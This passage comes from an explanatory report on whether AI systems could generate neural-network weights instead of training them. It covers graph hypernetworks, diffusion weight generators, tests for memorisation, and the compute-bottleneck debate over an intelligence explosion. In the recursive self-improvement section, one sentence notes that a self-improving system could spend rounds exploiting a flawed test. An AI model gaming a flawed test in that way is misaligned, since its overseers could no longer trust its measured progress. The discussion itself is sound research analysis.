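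One weakness of the comparison is that AlphaFold learned from many thousands of shapes that laboratories had already measured, whereas a lab that wants the best language model yet has no finished examples of that quality. Reading the data also takes a lot of computation. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the slopes. A generator as large as the model that read all the text once, without working out slopes, would still need a third of the computation that training does. It might save a much larger share of the time, because it could read different parts of the text at once on different chips, while training steps have to run in order. But the generators that Wang and colleagues describe work from far less, such as a handful of prompts or a short description of a dataset. So little input can't supply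 the facts a model needs, though it may be enough to adapt a model that already contains them.

Even a shortcut that worked might take more resources than training. For decades, general methods that use a lot of computation have outperformed methods that rely on clever design. Eth and Davidson reply that this happened while computing power grew exponentially and the number of researchers grew much more slowly. They argue that clever design would become more competitive with a fixed stock of chips and millions of AI systems doing research. They think these systems might then stop training networks altogether and design AI systems explicitly. This is speculative, but it is the most direct answer to the claim that training cannot be skipped.

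### A generator needs trained networks first

Someone has to pay for the networks that a generator learns from. Generation uses less computing than training overall only if

n(C_train − C_gen) > C_zoo + C_generator

The left side is the total saving across the n networks the lab wants. For each network, the lab saves the cost of ordinary training, C_train, minus the cost of generating the network and repairing any damage, C_gen. The right side is what the lab spends before it generates anything. C_zoo is the cost of training the collection of example networks (a "model zoo"), and C_generator is the cost of training the generator on them.

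The figures in this example are invented:

| GPU-hours | Adapters | Flagship models |
|---|---|---|
| Training one (C_train) | 2 | 10 million |
| Generating one (C_gen) | 0.01 | 1 million |
| Collection (C_zoo) | 10,000, for 5,000 adapters | 500 million, for 50 models |
| Generator (C_generator) | 5,000 | 5 million |
| Networks needed to come out ahead | 7,538 | 57 |

A company that makes a separate adapter for each of a million customers would use 2 million GPU-hours with ordinary training and 25,000 with a generator, including the collection. A lab that releases two flagship models a year would need more than 28 years before a generator saved compute overall, even though generation cuts the compute for each model by 90%.

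This fits Wang and colleagues' expectation that weight generation will first replace small jobs that developers repeat many times. They count more than 22,000 public adapters for Meta's LLaMA models alone, so adapter generators have plenty of examples to learn from. Trial models are another reasonable target, because one project can require thousands of them.

The best reply to the cost argument is that the collection may be free. If other people have already trained the 50 flagship models and shared their weights, the lab in the example pays only for the generator and saves money with its first model. Borth's figure of 350 GPU-hours likewise leaves out the training of the collection. But free collections are harder to use. According to *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (2026), several well-known generators learned from related networks made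 for the purpose, for example by saving many checkpoints from a single training run. These methods don't work as easily on public collections, where different people trained each network independently. The leading labs also keep the weights of their best models private. Finally, several generators have mostly copied their examples, and one that did so here would give the lab a model that already exists.

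The condition measures the amount of computing used rather than the time taken. A lab racing its competitors might be willing to use more GPU-hours to get its next model three months sooner, if a generator could produce one that was good enough.

### Experiments need chips

AI researchers who write code avoid both problems, because ordinary training still puts the information into the weights. But they have to find out which of their ideas work. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the sceptics' reasoning before disputing it. The sceptics argue that testing ideas requires experiments, which use computing power. Better planning gets more out of each chip, but only up to a point. After that, extra AI researchers add little, and progress slows because each new idea takes more experiments to find than the last.

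Economists have a standard formula for this situation:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

In AI research, Y is the pace of software progress, K is the computing power available for experiments, L is the amount of thinking that people and AI systems do, and α is the weight on computing power. The number ρ describes how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists often convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, thinking and computing power are substitutes, and enough thinking can make up for a shortage of chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed stock of chips limits the speed of progress no matter how many researchers are added. With equal weights (α = 0.5), the maximum speed is 2^(−1/ρ) times the current pace.

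| σ | ρ | Maximum speed, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 0 | no limit |

Epoch AI applied this reasoning using an estimate from American manufacturing, where σ is about 0.7 for workers and machines. It concluded that an acceleration driven by software alone would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold, but said it knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research itself.

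### Two opposite estimates from the same labs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ, which measures how easily labs can swap thinking and computing. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to wages. If the two are easy to swap, labs should have responded by buying a lot more computing per employee. Each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing went with about 2.6% more research computing per employee. That makes σ about 2.6, which implies that a shortage of chips wouldn't stop an acceleration.

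Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of computing power, because researchers may only learn what they need from experiments close in size to the largest training runs, which have grown enormously. If chips become 10 times cheaper but the largest run needs 1,000 times as much computing, a full-size experiment costs 100 times as much. On this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

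The two estimates thus give opposite results for the same labs and years, depending on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. The data are too weak to settle which is right. The staff counts include people who aren't researchers. For research computing, Whitfill and Wu had only a press report about OpenAI in 2024, so they assumed that every lab in every year spent a third as much on research computing as on training. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu coauthored, calls the findings inconclusive.

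A fixed supply of chips can prevent progress from accelerating even if it sets no maximum speed. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) consider the case where σ is exactly 1 and computing has a weight of two thirds. If the chips stay fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers then raises total research input by only 26%, since 2^(1/3) is 1.26. This cuts the effective value of r, which must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate, to a third, so their central estimate for language models would fall from 1.89 to about 0.6. Ho and Whitfill want labs to run experiments, such as randomly assigning computing budgets to teams. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff or twice the computing.

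Some forecasts leave out this bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the computing needed to run AI researchers, but not the computing needed for their experiments. It sets the substitution between research tasks at 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, and an intelligence explosion happens in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability, but accounting for a shortage of computing for experiments could only lower the figure.

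### Why supporters think the bottleneck is weaker

Forethought argues that estimates from manufacturing are a poor guide to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of workers to machines varied by about a factor of two, while full automation could multiply the amount of thinking by many thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. In a small survey, eight AI researchers estimated how fast progress would be if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee instead of its typical one. Their median guess was six times as fast.

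Experiments also need less computing as methods improve. If a better algorithm halves the computing needed to reach a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level. Eth and Davidson add that AI researchers could catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. Changes that avoid long training runs, such as better prompts, take less computing to test.

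Sceptics argue that labs need experiments near the size of their best models, and that these need more computing as the models grow. Forethought replies that the number of full-size experiments the world could run fell sharply over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of computing. Algorithms kept improving anyway. This is good evidence that full-size experiments aren't essential, but weaker evidence that algorithms would keep improving with a fixed stock of chips, because the total computing available for smaller experiments grew throughout the decade.

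Forethought also finds the low maximum speeds in the table implausible. If σ were 0.7, trillions of superintelligent researchers could make AI software improve only about six times as fast as today. Forethought thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, in which case the shortage of chips would hardly matter early in an acceleration but could stop it later. It gives a 10% to 40% chance that, despite the bottleneck, effective computing power for training would grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. This estimate is an informed guess, based partly on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help.

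### Improvements that need large models

Josephson argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest article for Epoch AI, that much of the dispute depends on whether important improvements found in small models also work in large ones. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. But it is easier to predict how a known method will perform in a larger model than whether a new idea will still help there.

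Some improvements may hardly show up in small models at all. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for pretraining 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. They illustrate an extreme version of this with a simple formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 does nothing until the lab gets more chips, so a million AI researchers could keep inventing better algorithms without producing a better model.

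The pattern may partly reflect what researchers chose to look for. Labs expected to have more chips every year, so they had little reason to look for methods that worked best on a fixed number. AI researchers with no prospect of new chips would look for such methods, though nobody knows how much they would find. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) corrects some earlier analyses in two ways. They underestimated how fast software was improving, and fixing this makes an explosion look more likely. They also left out improvements that depend on scale, and including these makes it look less likely.

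AI labs may be limited by coordination as well as by a shortage of chips. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that a lab with vast numbers of AI researchers needs ways to divide up their work, coordinate it and combine the results. These methods have usually improved fast enough to keep up with the supply of researchers, but automation could increase that supply much more quickly.

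### Repeated optimisation and recursive improvement

Suppose a program tunes a model by trying 100 learning rates, keeping the best one, and then doing the same for every other setting. The model improves each time, but the program gets no better at searching, and its gains will shrink as it runs out of useful settings. Recursive improvement requires the gains to improve the search itself. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines it as a process in which an AI system helps to modify itself, keeps the changes, and uses the revised system to make further improvements.

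In their September 2026 survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Hao Wu, Fan Xu and colleagues apply this distinction to the published research. They find that AI systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. But the studies don't establish that self-improvement can continue without restriction or reliably accelerate.

Showing that the loop accelerates would take more than a rising score. Researchers could have the original system and its improved version each try to improve a third system, with equal computing budgets so that neither does better just by using more computing. If the improved version achieved more on tests that neither had seen, the loop would be recursive. Researchers would then have to repeat the comparison over several rounds to see whether the gains grew or shrank.

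Hao Wu and colleagues also identify the quality of feedback as a central constraint. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a separate survey from July with the same main title, concludes that every kind of self-improvement depends on a reliable signal of what counts as better. If the test is flawed, the system can spend many rounds getting better at exploiting the flaw. This objection is tied to the shortage of chips because, for many changes to a model, the most reliable signal comes from an expensive training run.

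Supporters can fairly answer that a lack of proof isn't evidence of a limit, especially when the systems are so new. The feedback loop that matters may also involve a whole lab, which small experiments don't capture. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate what that larger loop would require, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Progress would keep accelerating without more chips or people if each extra point on the index made AI research about 15% more productive.

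Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but also that the value of each point has been rising. The gain over the same 16 points would have had to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold.

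## Can one network write all the weights of another?

Two kinds of generator can already write every weight of a small or medium-sized network. A graph hypernetwork takes a network's layout and predicts weights for it. It can handle layouts it wasn't trained on, but the resulting networks are much less accurate than trained ones. A diffusion model learns from a collection of trained networks and produces more of the same kind. Its networks can be about as accurate as trained ones, but some diffusion models copy or blend the networks they learned from.

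### How a graph hypernetwork works

The earliest hypernetworks, from 2016, could write weights only for one fixed architecture. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Build AI That Builds AI* describes how Mengye Ren, Chris Zhang and Raquel Urtasun built a graph hypernetwork in 2018 that could handle many different architectures. They used it to rank candidate architectures, so its weights only had to be good enough to show which were better. In *Parameter Prediction for Unseen Deep Architectures*, Knyazev, Drozdzal and colleagues (2021) built GHN-2 to predict weights that would work well in their own right.

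GHN-2 first turns the architecture into a graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows. Each node stands for one operation, such as multiplying by a layer's weights or adding two results, and the arrows show where each result goes. The team defined 15 kinds of operation, enough to describe most image networks of the time. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with about 24 million weights, becomes a graph of 161 nodes. Each node starts with a code for its operation and the shape of the weights it needs, and GHN-2 turns this code into a list of 32 numbers.

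At this stage, two identical layers at opposite ends of the network have identical lists, although they do different jobs. The nodes therefore pass messages to each other:

message to v = sum of M(h_u) over the nodes u that feed into v

new h_v = U(h_v, message to v)

Here h_v is node v's list of numbers, and M and U are small networks inside GHN-2. GHN-2 updates the nodes one at a time, first in the order data flows through the network and then in reverse, so each list ends up depending on what comes before and after the node. Information tends to fade along a chain of hundreds of nodes, so GHN-2 also has direct links between nodes up to 50 steps apart, with weaker messages over longer distances.

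A decoder then turns each node's list into a block of weights, which GHN-2 cuts down or repeats to fill the layer. The block covers 64 inputs and 64 outputs, so a ResNet-50 layer with 512 of each gets 64 copies. Neurons with the same incoming weights give the same output, so such a layer computes at most 64 different outputs instead of 512. GHN-2 writes all 24 million weights of a ResNet-50 in one pass, but many of them are repeats.

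Training GHN-2 doesn't require a collection of finished networks. At each step, the training program picks eight layouts from a set of a million random ones, has GHN-2 predict weights for them, and runs a batch of images through the resulting networks. Gradient descent then changes GHN-2's own weights, θ, to reduce the total loss:

minimise over θ: the sum of Loss(f(x; a, H(a; θ)), y) over all layouts a and images x

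H(a; θ) is the set of weights that GHN-2 predicts for layout a, f is the answer that the resulting network gives for image x, and y is the correct answer. This method avoids the need to build a model zoo, but it still requires ordinary training, because the hypernetwork learns about the images through gradient descent. The team had to train a separate GHN-2 for each collection of images.

### How good the predicted weights are

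Knyazev and colleagues used two image collections. CIFAR-10 has small pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The ImageNet figures below are top-5 scores, which count an answer as correct if the right category is among the network's five best guesses.

| Networks and test | GHN-2, no further training | Brief ordinary training | Longer ordinary training |
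|---|---|---|---|
| 500 new layouts, CIFAR-10 (average) | 66.9% | 69.2% (5 passes) | 88.5% (50 passes) |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 58.6% | 78.2% (5 passes) | 93.5% (50 passes) |
| 500 new layouts, ImageNet (average) | 27.2% | 25.6% (half a pass) | 37.7% (1 pass) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 5.3% | 34.8% (half a pass) | 92.9% (100 passes) |

Knyazev and colleagues also report that some networks approach 50% on ImageNet. That figure comes from the best of the 500 new layouts, which had a top-5 accuracy of 48.3%. ResNet-50 scored 5.3%, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Quanta Magazine reports the 27.2% average without saying that it is top-5 accuracy, which makes it sound better than it is.

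GHN-2 took about 0.3 seconds to write the weights of one network for ImageNet. Ordinary training took roughly 10,000 times as long to reach the same accuracy, but a network reaches that accuracy after only about half a pass through the data. A lab that wants a finished model would still have to do nearly all of the training.

More encouragingly, GHN-2 worked on networks much larger than any it had trained on. Its training layouts had at most about 3 million weights. On a set of 100 very wide layouts, with 39 million to 101 million weights each, the networks it wrote still averaged 64.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. If that held at every size, developers could save compute by training a hypernetwork on small networks and using it to write large ones. The repeated blocks may explain some of this success, though, because a wide network full of copies behaves much like a narrow one. Such a network wouldn't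 gain the extra ability that usually makes a larger network worth building.

*Can We Scale Transformers to Predict Parameters of Diverse ImageNet Models?* (Knyazev, Hwang and Lacoste-Julien, 2023) introduced GHN-3, a much larger hypernetwork. GHN-2 had 2.3 million weights, and bigger versions were too slow to train because it updated the nodes one at a time. GHN-3 uses a transformer, the design behind language models, to update all the nodes at once. Its largest version has 654 million weights.

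The team tested GHN-3 on 74 well-known architectures from PyTorch, a standard software library. Without further training, the ten best networks averaged 11.5% on ImageNet, this time counting only the first guess. The published, fully trained versions of the library's best networks average 84.2%. GHN-3 was more useful as a starting point. After one pass through the data, 55 of the 74 networks did better from GHN-3's weights than from random ones. The team then trained three networks for 90 passes:

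| Network | Starting weights | After 1 pass | After 45 passes | After 90 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Random | 20.6% | 67.3% | 76.0% |
| ResNet-50 | GHN-3 | 35.0% | 73.5% | 76.2% |
| ResNet-152 | Random | 19.7% | 70.5% | 78.2% |
| ResNet-152 | GHN-3 | 34.3% | 75.9% | 78.1% |
| Swin-T | Random | 18.4% | 72.7% | 75.6% |
| Swin-T | GHN-3 | 27.1% | 73.7% | 76.4% |

The two ResNets' large early lead had almost vanished by the end of training. Only Swin-T, a small transformer for images, finished noticeably better. This fits the suspicion that generated weights mainly replace the quick gains at the start of training. A developer who could accept 73.5% accuracy from a ResNet-50 would save about half the training run, but getting the best result still takes nearly all of it.

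Producing the head start also takes compute. Fully training a ResNet-50 took about 1.6 GPU-days on the team's chips, while training a version of the largest GHN-3 took about 38, roughly as much as training 24 ResNet-50s. The team has released GHN-3 publicly, so other developers can skip that training if they want image networks for ImageNet or something similar.

GHN-3 also gives different networks very similar weights. Knyazev and colleagues compared layers of the same shape across the 74 networks, using a measure that is 0 when two sets of weights follow the same pattern and close to 1 when they are unrelated. For one common type of large layer, the measure averaged 0.895 between trained networks and 0.095 between networks with predicted weights. GHN-3 seems to have learned something like a good generic layer, which it adjusts slightly for each layout.

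### Generating weights by diffusion

Many image generators use diffusion, and since 2022 researchers have applied the same method to weights. The training program takes a finished network and mixes its weights with random noise:

noisy weights = √a × trained weights + √(1 − a) × noise

The trained weights are almost intact when a is close to 1 and almost entirely noise when a is close to 0. The generator takes the noisy weights as input and learns to predict the noise in them. To write a new network, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step until usable weights remain.

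Diffusion models are trained to match the finished weights in a collection of trained networks, whether or not the resulting network works. A graph hypernetwork's loss depends only on how well the networks it generates perform. This probably explains much of the difference in their results. Diffusion models reproduce the fine detail of trained weights, which hypernetworks don't, but their training does less to encourage weights that weren't in the collection.

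G.pt, the earliest of the well-known diffusion systems, came closest to replacing training itself. Peebles, Radosavovic and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Learning to Learn with Generative Models of Neural Network Checkpoints*. They trained it on checkpoints from many training runs, each labelled with its loss or another measure of performance. A user gives G.pt a network's current weights and a target loss, and it returns updated weights that should reach the target. Ideally, one such update would replace thousands of steps of gradient descent. But G.pt needed 23 million checkpoints, worked for one layout at a time, and could only write networks with fewer than 10,000 weights.

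HyperDiffusion (2023) generates small networks that each store a single 3D shape, such as an aeroplane. P-diff (2024) mainly generates weights for parts of image classifiers. In one of its main experiments, it was trained on 300 checkpoints of the network ResNet-18 and generated weights for only two of the normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network.

### RPG: 200 million weights in about a minute

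A generator that handles all of a network's weights at once soon runs out of memory. One that handles them in separate pieces must make the pieces fit together. In *Recurrent Diffusion for Large-Scale Parameter Generation*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) swapped some weights between two trained copies of the same small network, and its accuracy fell sharply. Their generator, RPG, is designed to keep the pieces consistent.

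RPG separates the weights by layer and rescales each layer to a common range. It then cuts each layer into equal pieces called tokens, usually 8,192 weights long. Each token is labeled with its layer and its position in that layer. A recurrent network processes these labels in order, keeping a running memory, and produces a summary of what each token should contain. A diffusion model then uses the summary to turn random noise into the token's weights. When the team removed the running memory, so that RPG wrote each token on its own, the resulting networks did no better than guessing.

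Full-sized networks from RPG matched trained ones closely on ImageNet:

| Network | Weights | Trained | RPG average | RPG best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 5.7 million | 74.9% | 75.3% | 75.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 79.8% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| ViT-Base | 86.6 million | 84.4% | 84.4% | 84.6% |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 197.8 million | 85.8% | 85.5% | 85.8% |

Writing the ConvNeXt-Large network took 1.3 minutes on one H100 chip. RPG's results are much better than GHN-2's 5.3% top-5 score for a ResNet-50 four years earlier, but the two systems did very different jobs. GHN-2 had never seen a ResNet-50, while RPG learned from 50 slightly different versions of each ImageNet network it had to write. To make these versions, Wang, Tang and colleagues downloaded a model that someone else had already trained, fine-tuned it a little further, and saved 50 checkpoints.

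The method also depends on choosing a good token length. The generated ViT-Base got 0.2% of answers right with tokens of 4,096 weights, 45.3% with 8,192, and 84.4% with 16,384. Longer tokens use more memory, so generating larger networks may require more than adding tokens of the same length.

Wang, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that RPG can't yet write weights for new architectures and models only one task at a time. They describe AI that creates AI as a distant goal.

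### Zeng and colleagues' test for copying

A generated network can be accurate simply because it is a copy of an accurate one. In *Generative Modeling of Weights*, Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025) checked four generators for such copying: G.pt, HyperDiffusion, p-diff and Hyper-Representations. The last is an earlier system from Damian Borth's group that compresses networks and generates new ones from the compressed versions.

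They first measured how far each generated network was from the most similar network in the training collection. They calculated this distance by squaring the difference between each pair of corresponding weights, adding up the squares and taking the square root. If a method used reordered copies of its training networks, they compared its output with the training networks under every possible order of the neurons, so that a reordered copy wouldn't be counted as new. Hyper-Representations damages networks slightly when it compresses them, so they compared its output with the reconstructed training networks.

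If a generator had learned to produce new networks, its outputs should be about as far from the training networks as those are from each other. For three of the four methods, they were closer:

| Generator | Training network to the nearest other one | Generated network to the nearest training one |
|---|---|---|
| HyperDiffusion | 109.5 | 7.0 |
| Hyper-Representations | 50.0 | 8.1 |
| G.pt | 3.6 | 2.3 |
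| p-diff | 0.3 | 5.4 |

These are averages, and the networks differ in size, so the figures can only be compared within a row. HyperDiffusion's result is the clearest. Of the networks it generated, 94.4% were within a distance of 10 of a training network, while no two training networks were within 50 of each other. The shapes stored in the generated networks were also nearly identical to the originals, apart from small details such as the edges of an aeroplane's wings. This measure gives weaker evidence against G.pt, because its training networks were already close together.

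P-diff is less of an exception than it looks, because its training networks were consecutive checkpoints from a single run and so were almost identical. When Zeng and colleagues trained 20 networks of the same kind from scratch, each was about 44 away from its nearest neighbour, so p-diff's distance of 5.4 is small by comparison.

Networks with similar weights can still behave differently, so the researchers also compared the networks' mistakes. For each pair, they divided the number of test images both networks got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. If two networks each misclassify 100 images and share 60 of those errors, the similarity is 60/140, or 0.43. They recorded each generated network's highest similarity to any training network.

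This allowed a comparison with adding random noise to a trained network's weights, which makes a "new" network with very little compute. More noise makes the network's mistakes more distinctive but also lowers its accuracy. A worthwhile generator should therefore produce networks that are more accurate than noisy ones whose mistakes are equally distinctive. G.pt and Hyper-Representations failed this test, since the noisy networks were often at least as accurate. HyperDiffusion did no better than noise on the equivalent test for 3D shapes.

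P-diff passed, and its networks were even more accurate than the ones it had learned from. But when the researchers looked at individual weights, they found that p-diff's values clustered around the average of the training values. Averaging several networks fine-tuned from the same base often raises accuracy, so they tried it here. Averaging 16 randomly chosen checkpoints gave networks with about the same accuracy and similarity as p-diff's, so simple averaging could replace the generator.

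Zeng and colleagues also tried to stop the copying. They trained the generators for less time, made them larger and smaller, and added noise and other standard safeguards against memorising, but nothing made the outputs much more novel without making them worse. They also gave HyperDiffusion copies of its training networks with the neurons reordered, so that it might learn that the order doesn't matter, but it then stopped producing recognisable shapes.

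A lack of examples doesn't fully explain the copying. HyperDiffusion learned from 2,749 networks, and an ordinary image generator trained on the same number of flower pictures produced new flowers. It mostly made copies when trained on only 100. Weights may be harder to learn from than pictures. By one estimate, it takes about 24 numbers to describe how CIFAR-10 pictures differ from each other, but about 100 to describe how networks trained on those pictures differ. The researchers don't know whether this causes the copying.

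### What proponents changed

One reply is that the training collections were too uniform. Zhang, Liu and Guan (2025) found support for this in *Reimagining Parameter Space Exploration with Diffusion Models*, where they trained a generator to produce adapters for wildlife-recognition models. The generated adapters were almost identical to the saved ones when the collection included a checkpoint from every training step. Saving a checkpoint only every 100 steps made the collection more varied, and the closest match fell to a similarity of about 0.89, where 1 means identical direction. The generated adapters remained about as accurate as the fine-tuned ones.

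This answers the criticism of p-diff better than the criticism of HyperDiffusion. Variety among the training networks helps, but HyperDiffusion's training networks came from separate runs and differed widely, and it still copied them.

Wang, Tang and colleagues ran the noise comparison on RPG, which Zeng and colleagues hadn't tested, and found that RPG's networks were more accurate than noisy ones with similar behaviour. But P-diff also passed this comparison, and simple averaging explained its success. For its ImageNet networks, RPG learned from collections like P-diff's, made up of many checkpoints from one fine-tuning run, so outperforming noisy networks doesn't show that RPG does more than average. The small gains in the table are also consistent with averaging. For ViT-Tiny, the best generated network scored 75.4%, and the best checkpoint RPG learned from scored 75.2%.

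Gupta, Biggs and colleagues (2026), in *DeepWeightFlow*, responded to Zeng and colleagues by changing the training data. For each kind of network, they trained 100 copies from different random starting weights and kept only the finished versions. They also lined up the neurons of these networks before training the generator. Instead of diffusion, they used a related method called flow matching, which draws a straight line from noise to each trained network:

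point on the line = (1 − t) × noise + t × trained weights

The generator learns which direction to move in from any point between noise and a working network. To write a new network, it starts from random noise and follows those directions, which takes seconds. Training the generator takes around ten minutes for most networks, compared with several hours for RPG.

The results were close to those of ordinary training. Generated ResNet-18 classifiers got 93.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.5% for the originals. Generated 118-million-weight versions of the language model BERT predicted ratings from Yelp reviews as well as the originals.

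It is less clear whether these networks are new. In a test with small networks that read handwritten digits, the generated networks made different mistakes from both the originals and noisy versions of the originals, which is evidence against simple copying. But they overlapped with lightly noised networks in both accuracy and similarity to the originals, so by Zeng and colleagues' standard the generator did no better than adding noise to the originals.

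For larger networks, the method limits how new the generated networks can be. To save memory, Gupta and colleagues first reduce the training networks to the main directions in which they differ, and the generator works only with those directions. A hundred networks can differ from their average in at most 99 independent directions. Every generated ResNet-18 is therefore a weighted blend of the 100 originals, apart from some running averages that the team recalculates from the images. When the team skipped lining up the neurons, accuracy was almost the same, at 93.5%. Blends of networks with mismatched neurons usually work badly, so the networks generated without this step may each be close to a single original.

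### New tasks and new layouts

A generator would be more useful to developers if it could write networks for tasks it wasn't trained on. Wang, Tang and colleagues tested RPG on this by turning CIFAR-10 into 1,022 yes-or-no tasks. Each task divides the ten categories into two groups, such as ships and trucks against everything else. They trained networks for all of the tasks, trained RPG on the networks for 1,002 of them, and used it to write networks for the other 20. In the ten cases they list, RPG's networks scored 92.9% to 96.6%, compared with 96.7% to 98.9% for networks trained the ordinary way.

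This is some of the best evidence that a generator can do more than copy. Almost every missing task had neighbours in the collection that differed in the placement of just one category. A copy of a neighbour's network would have put that category in the wrong group and scored about 88%. RPG did better, so it must have combined what it had learned from several tasks. Still, it had seen 98% of all possible tasks, and every task grouped the same ten categories differently.

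Zhang and colleagues set a harder test with much less coverage. Their generator learned from adapters for cameras at ten places in the Serengeti and used a background photograph of a place to decide which adapter to write. For the ten places it knew, its adapters worked about as well as ordinary fine-tuning. For five new places, they made almost no difference:

| New location | Model without an adapter | With a generated adapter |
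|---|---|---|
| D03 | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| D04 | 82.6% | 82.5% |
| E03 | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| E01 | 97.9% | 97.7% |
| F05 | 85.8% | 86.0% |

The table shows only the version trained on the least similar adapters. The other two versions never clearly beat the model without an adapter either. Ten places may be too few to learn which weights suit a landscape. If so, a larger collection would help, as it seems to have helped RPG, but the collection would have to cover the range of tasks that users want.

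*NNiT* (Kim, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) instead deals with new layouts. Most diffusion methods turn a network's weights into one long list, so widening a layer shifts the position of everything after it. NNiT treats each layer's weights as a picture and cuts it into small square patches, so a wider layer is a bigger picture with more patches.

This only works if neighbouring weights are related, as neighbouring pixels are. Neighbouring weights usually aren't, because ordinary training leaves neurons in an arbitrary order. Kim and colleagues solved this by generating the training examples with graph hypernetworks, which consistently put similar weights in similar places. They trained 128 hypernetworks to produce networks that control a simulated robot arm, and kept 6,400 of those networks.

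NNiT generated networks for eight layouts, out of 72, that had been held back for testing. These networks succeeded in 99% of attempts at picking up a cube, 100% at pushing one and 86% at stacking, compared with 59%, 89% and 42% for an earlier diffusion method. These figures are for the ten best networks out of every 100 generated. Selecting the best ten is reasonable for a developer who can test all 100 in a simulator, but it would be expensive for large models.

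NNiT improves on methods that fail as soon as a layer changes size, but it was tested only on a narrow range of networks. Every network had four hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. The new layouts were different combinations of these sizes, so NNiT never had to generate a layer wider than those it was trained on. The networks were also tiny, with at most about 12,500 weights between their hidden layers. Gupta and colleagues tried to make one DeepWeightFlow generator handle several architectures, but found the results unpromising.

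### How far this is from a frontier model

Size may be the easier problem. If RPG kept the same speed, it could write a network the size of Olmo 3, which has 32 billion weights, in about three and a half hours. Even if it were 100 times slower, it would take about two weeks, compared with 47 days for Olmo 3's pretraining. Nobody knows whether the method would still work at that size, where the sequence would have around two million tokens even with the longest tokens the team tried. Gupta and colleagues think their method might reach about a billion weights, but leave that to future work.

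Getting the training examples is much harder. A lab using RPG's ImageNet method would fine-tune a finished 32-billion-weight model and save 50 checkpoints, so it would need to have the model already. With DeepWeightFlow's method, it would train 100 such models from scratch, which would take Olmo 3's cluster almost 13 years. Either method would probably produce another model about as good as the examples.

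The networks these generators produce are at best slightly better than the ones they were trained on, and averaging could explain many of the largest gains. Prompting a generator for better networks than those it was trained on hasn't worked so far. When Zeng and colleagues prompted G.pt for networks with a loss of zero, which is lower than any real network achieves, the results scored 94.0%, compared with 94.4% for the training networks.

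Graph hypernetworks avoid this limit because they learn from data and could in principle write a network better than any existing one. But each training step runs data through the networks the hypernetwork writes and then computes the gradients. With frontier-sized networks, every step would take at least as much compute as a step of ordinary training. The hypernetwork would have to learn on small networks and then write a large one, as GHN-2 did with its widest architectures. Those networks scored 64.0% on CIFAR-10, and 50 passes of ordinary training brought them to 88.9%.

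## Can generated adapters replace retraining?

Generated adapters can already replace some fine-tuning. They take seconds to make, and on familiar kinds of task they work almost as well as adapters trained in the ordinary way. Retraining is harder to replace, because a new generation of models has to do things the old one couldn't. The adapters generated so far mostly help a model use abilities it already has, or remember a document it could have read.

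### Why an adapter is an easier target

A single weight matrix in a large language model might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16,777,216 weights. Full fine-tuning can change all of them. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

adapted W = W + B × A

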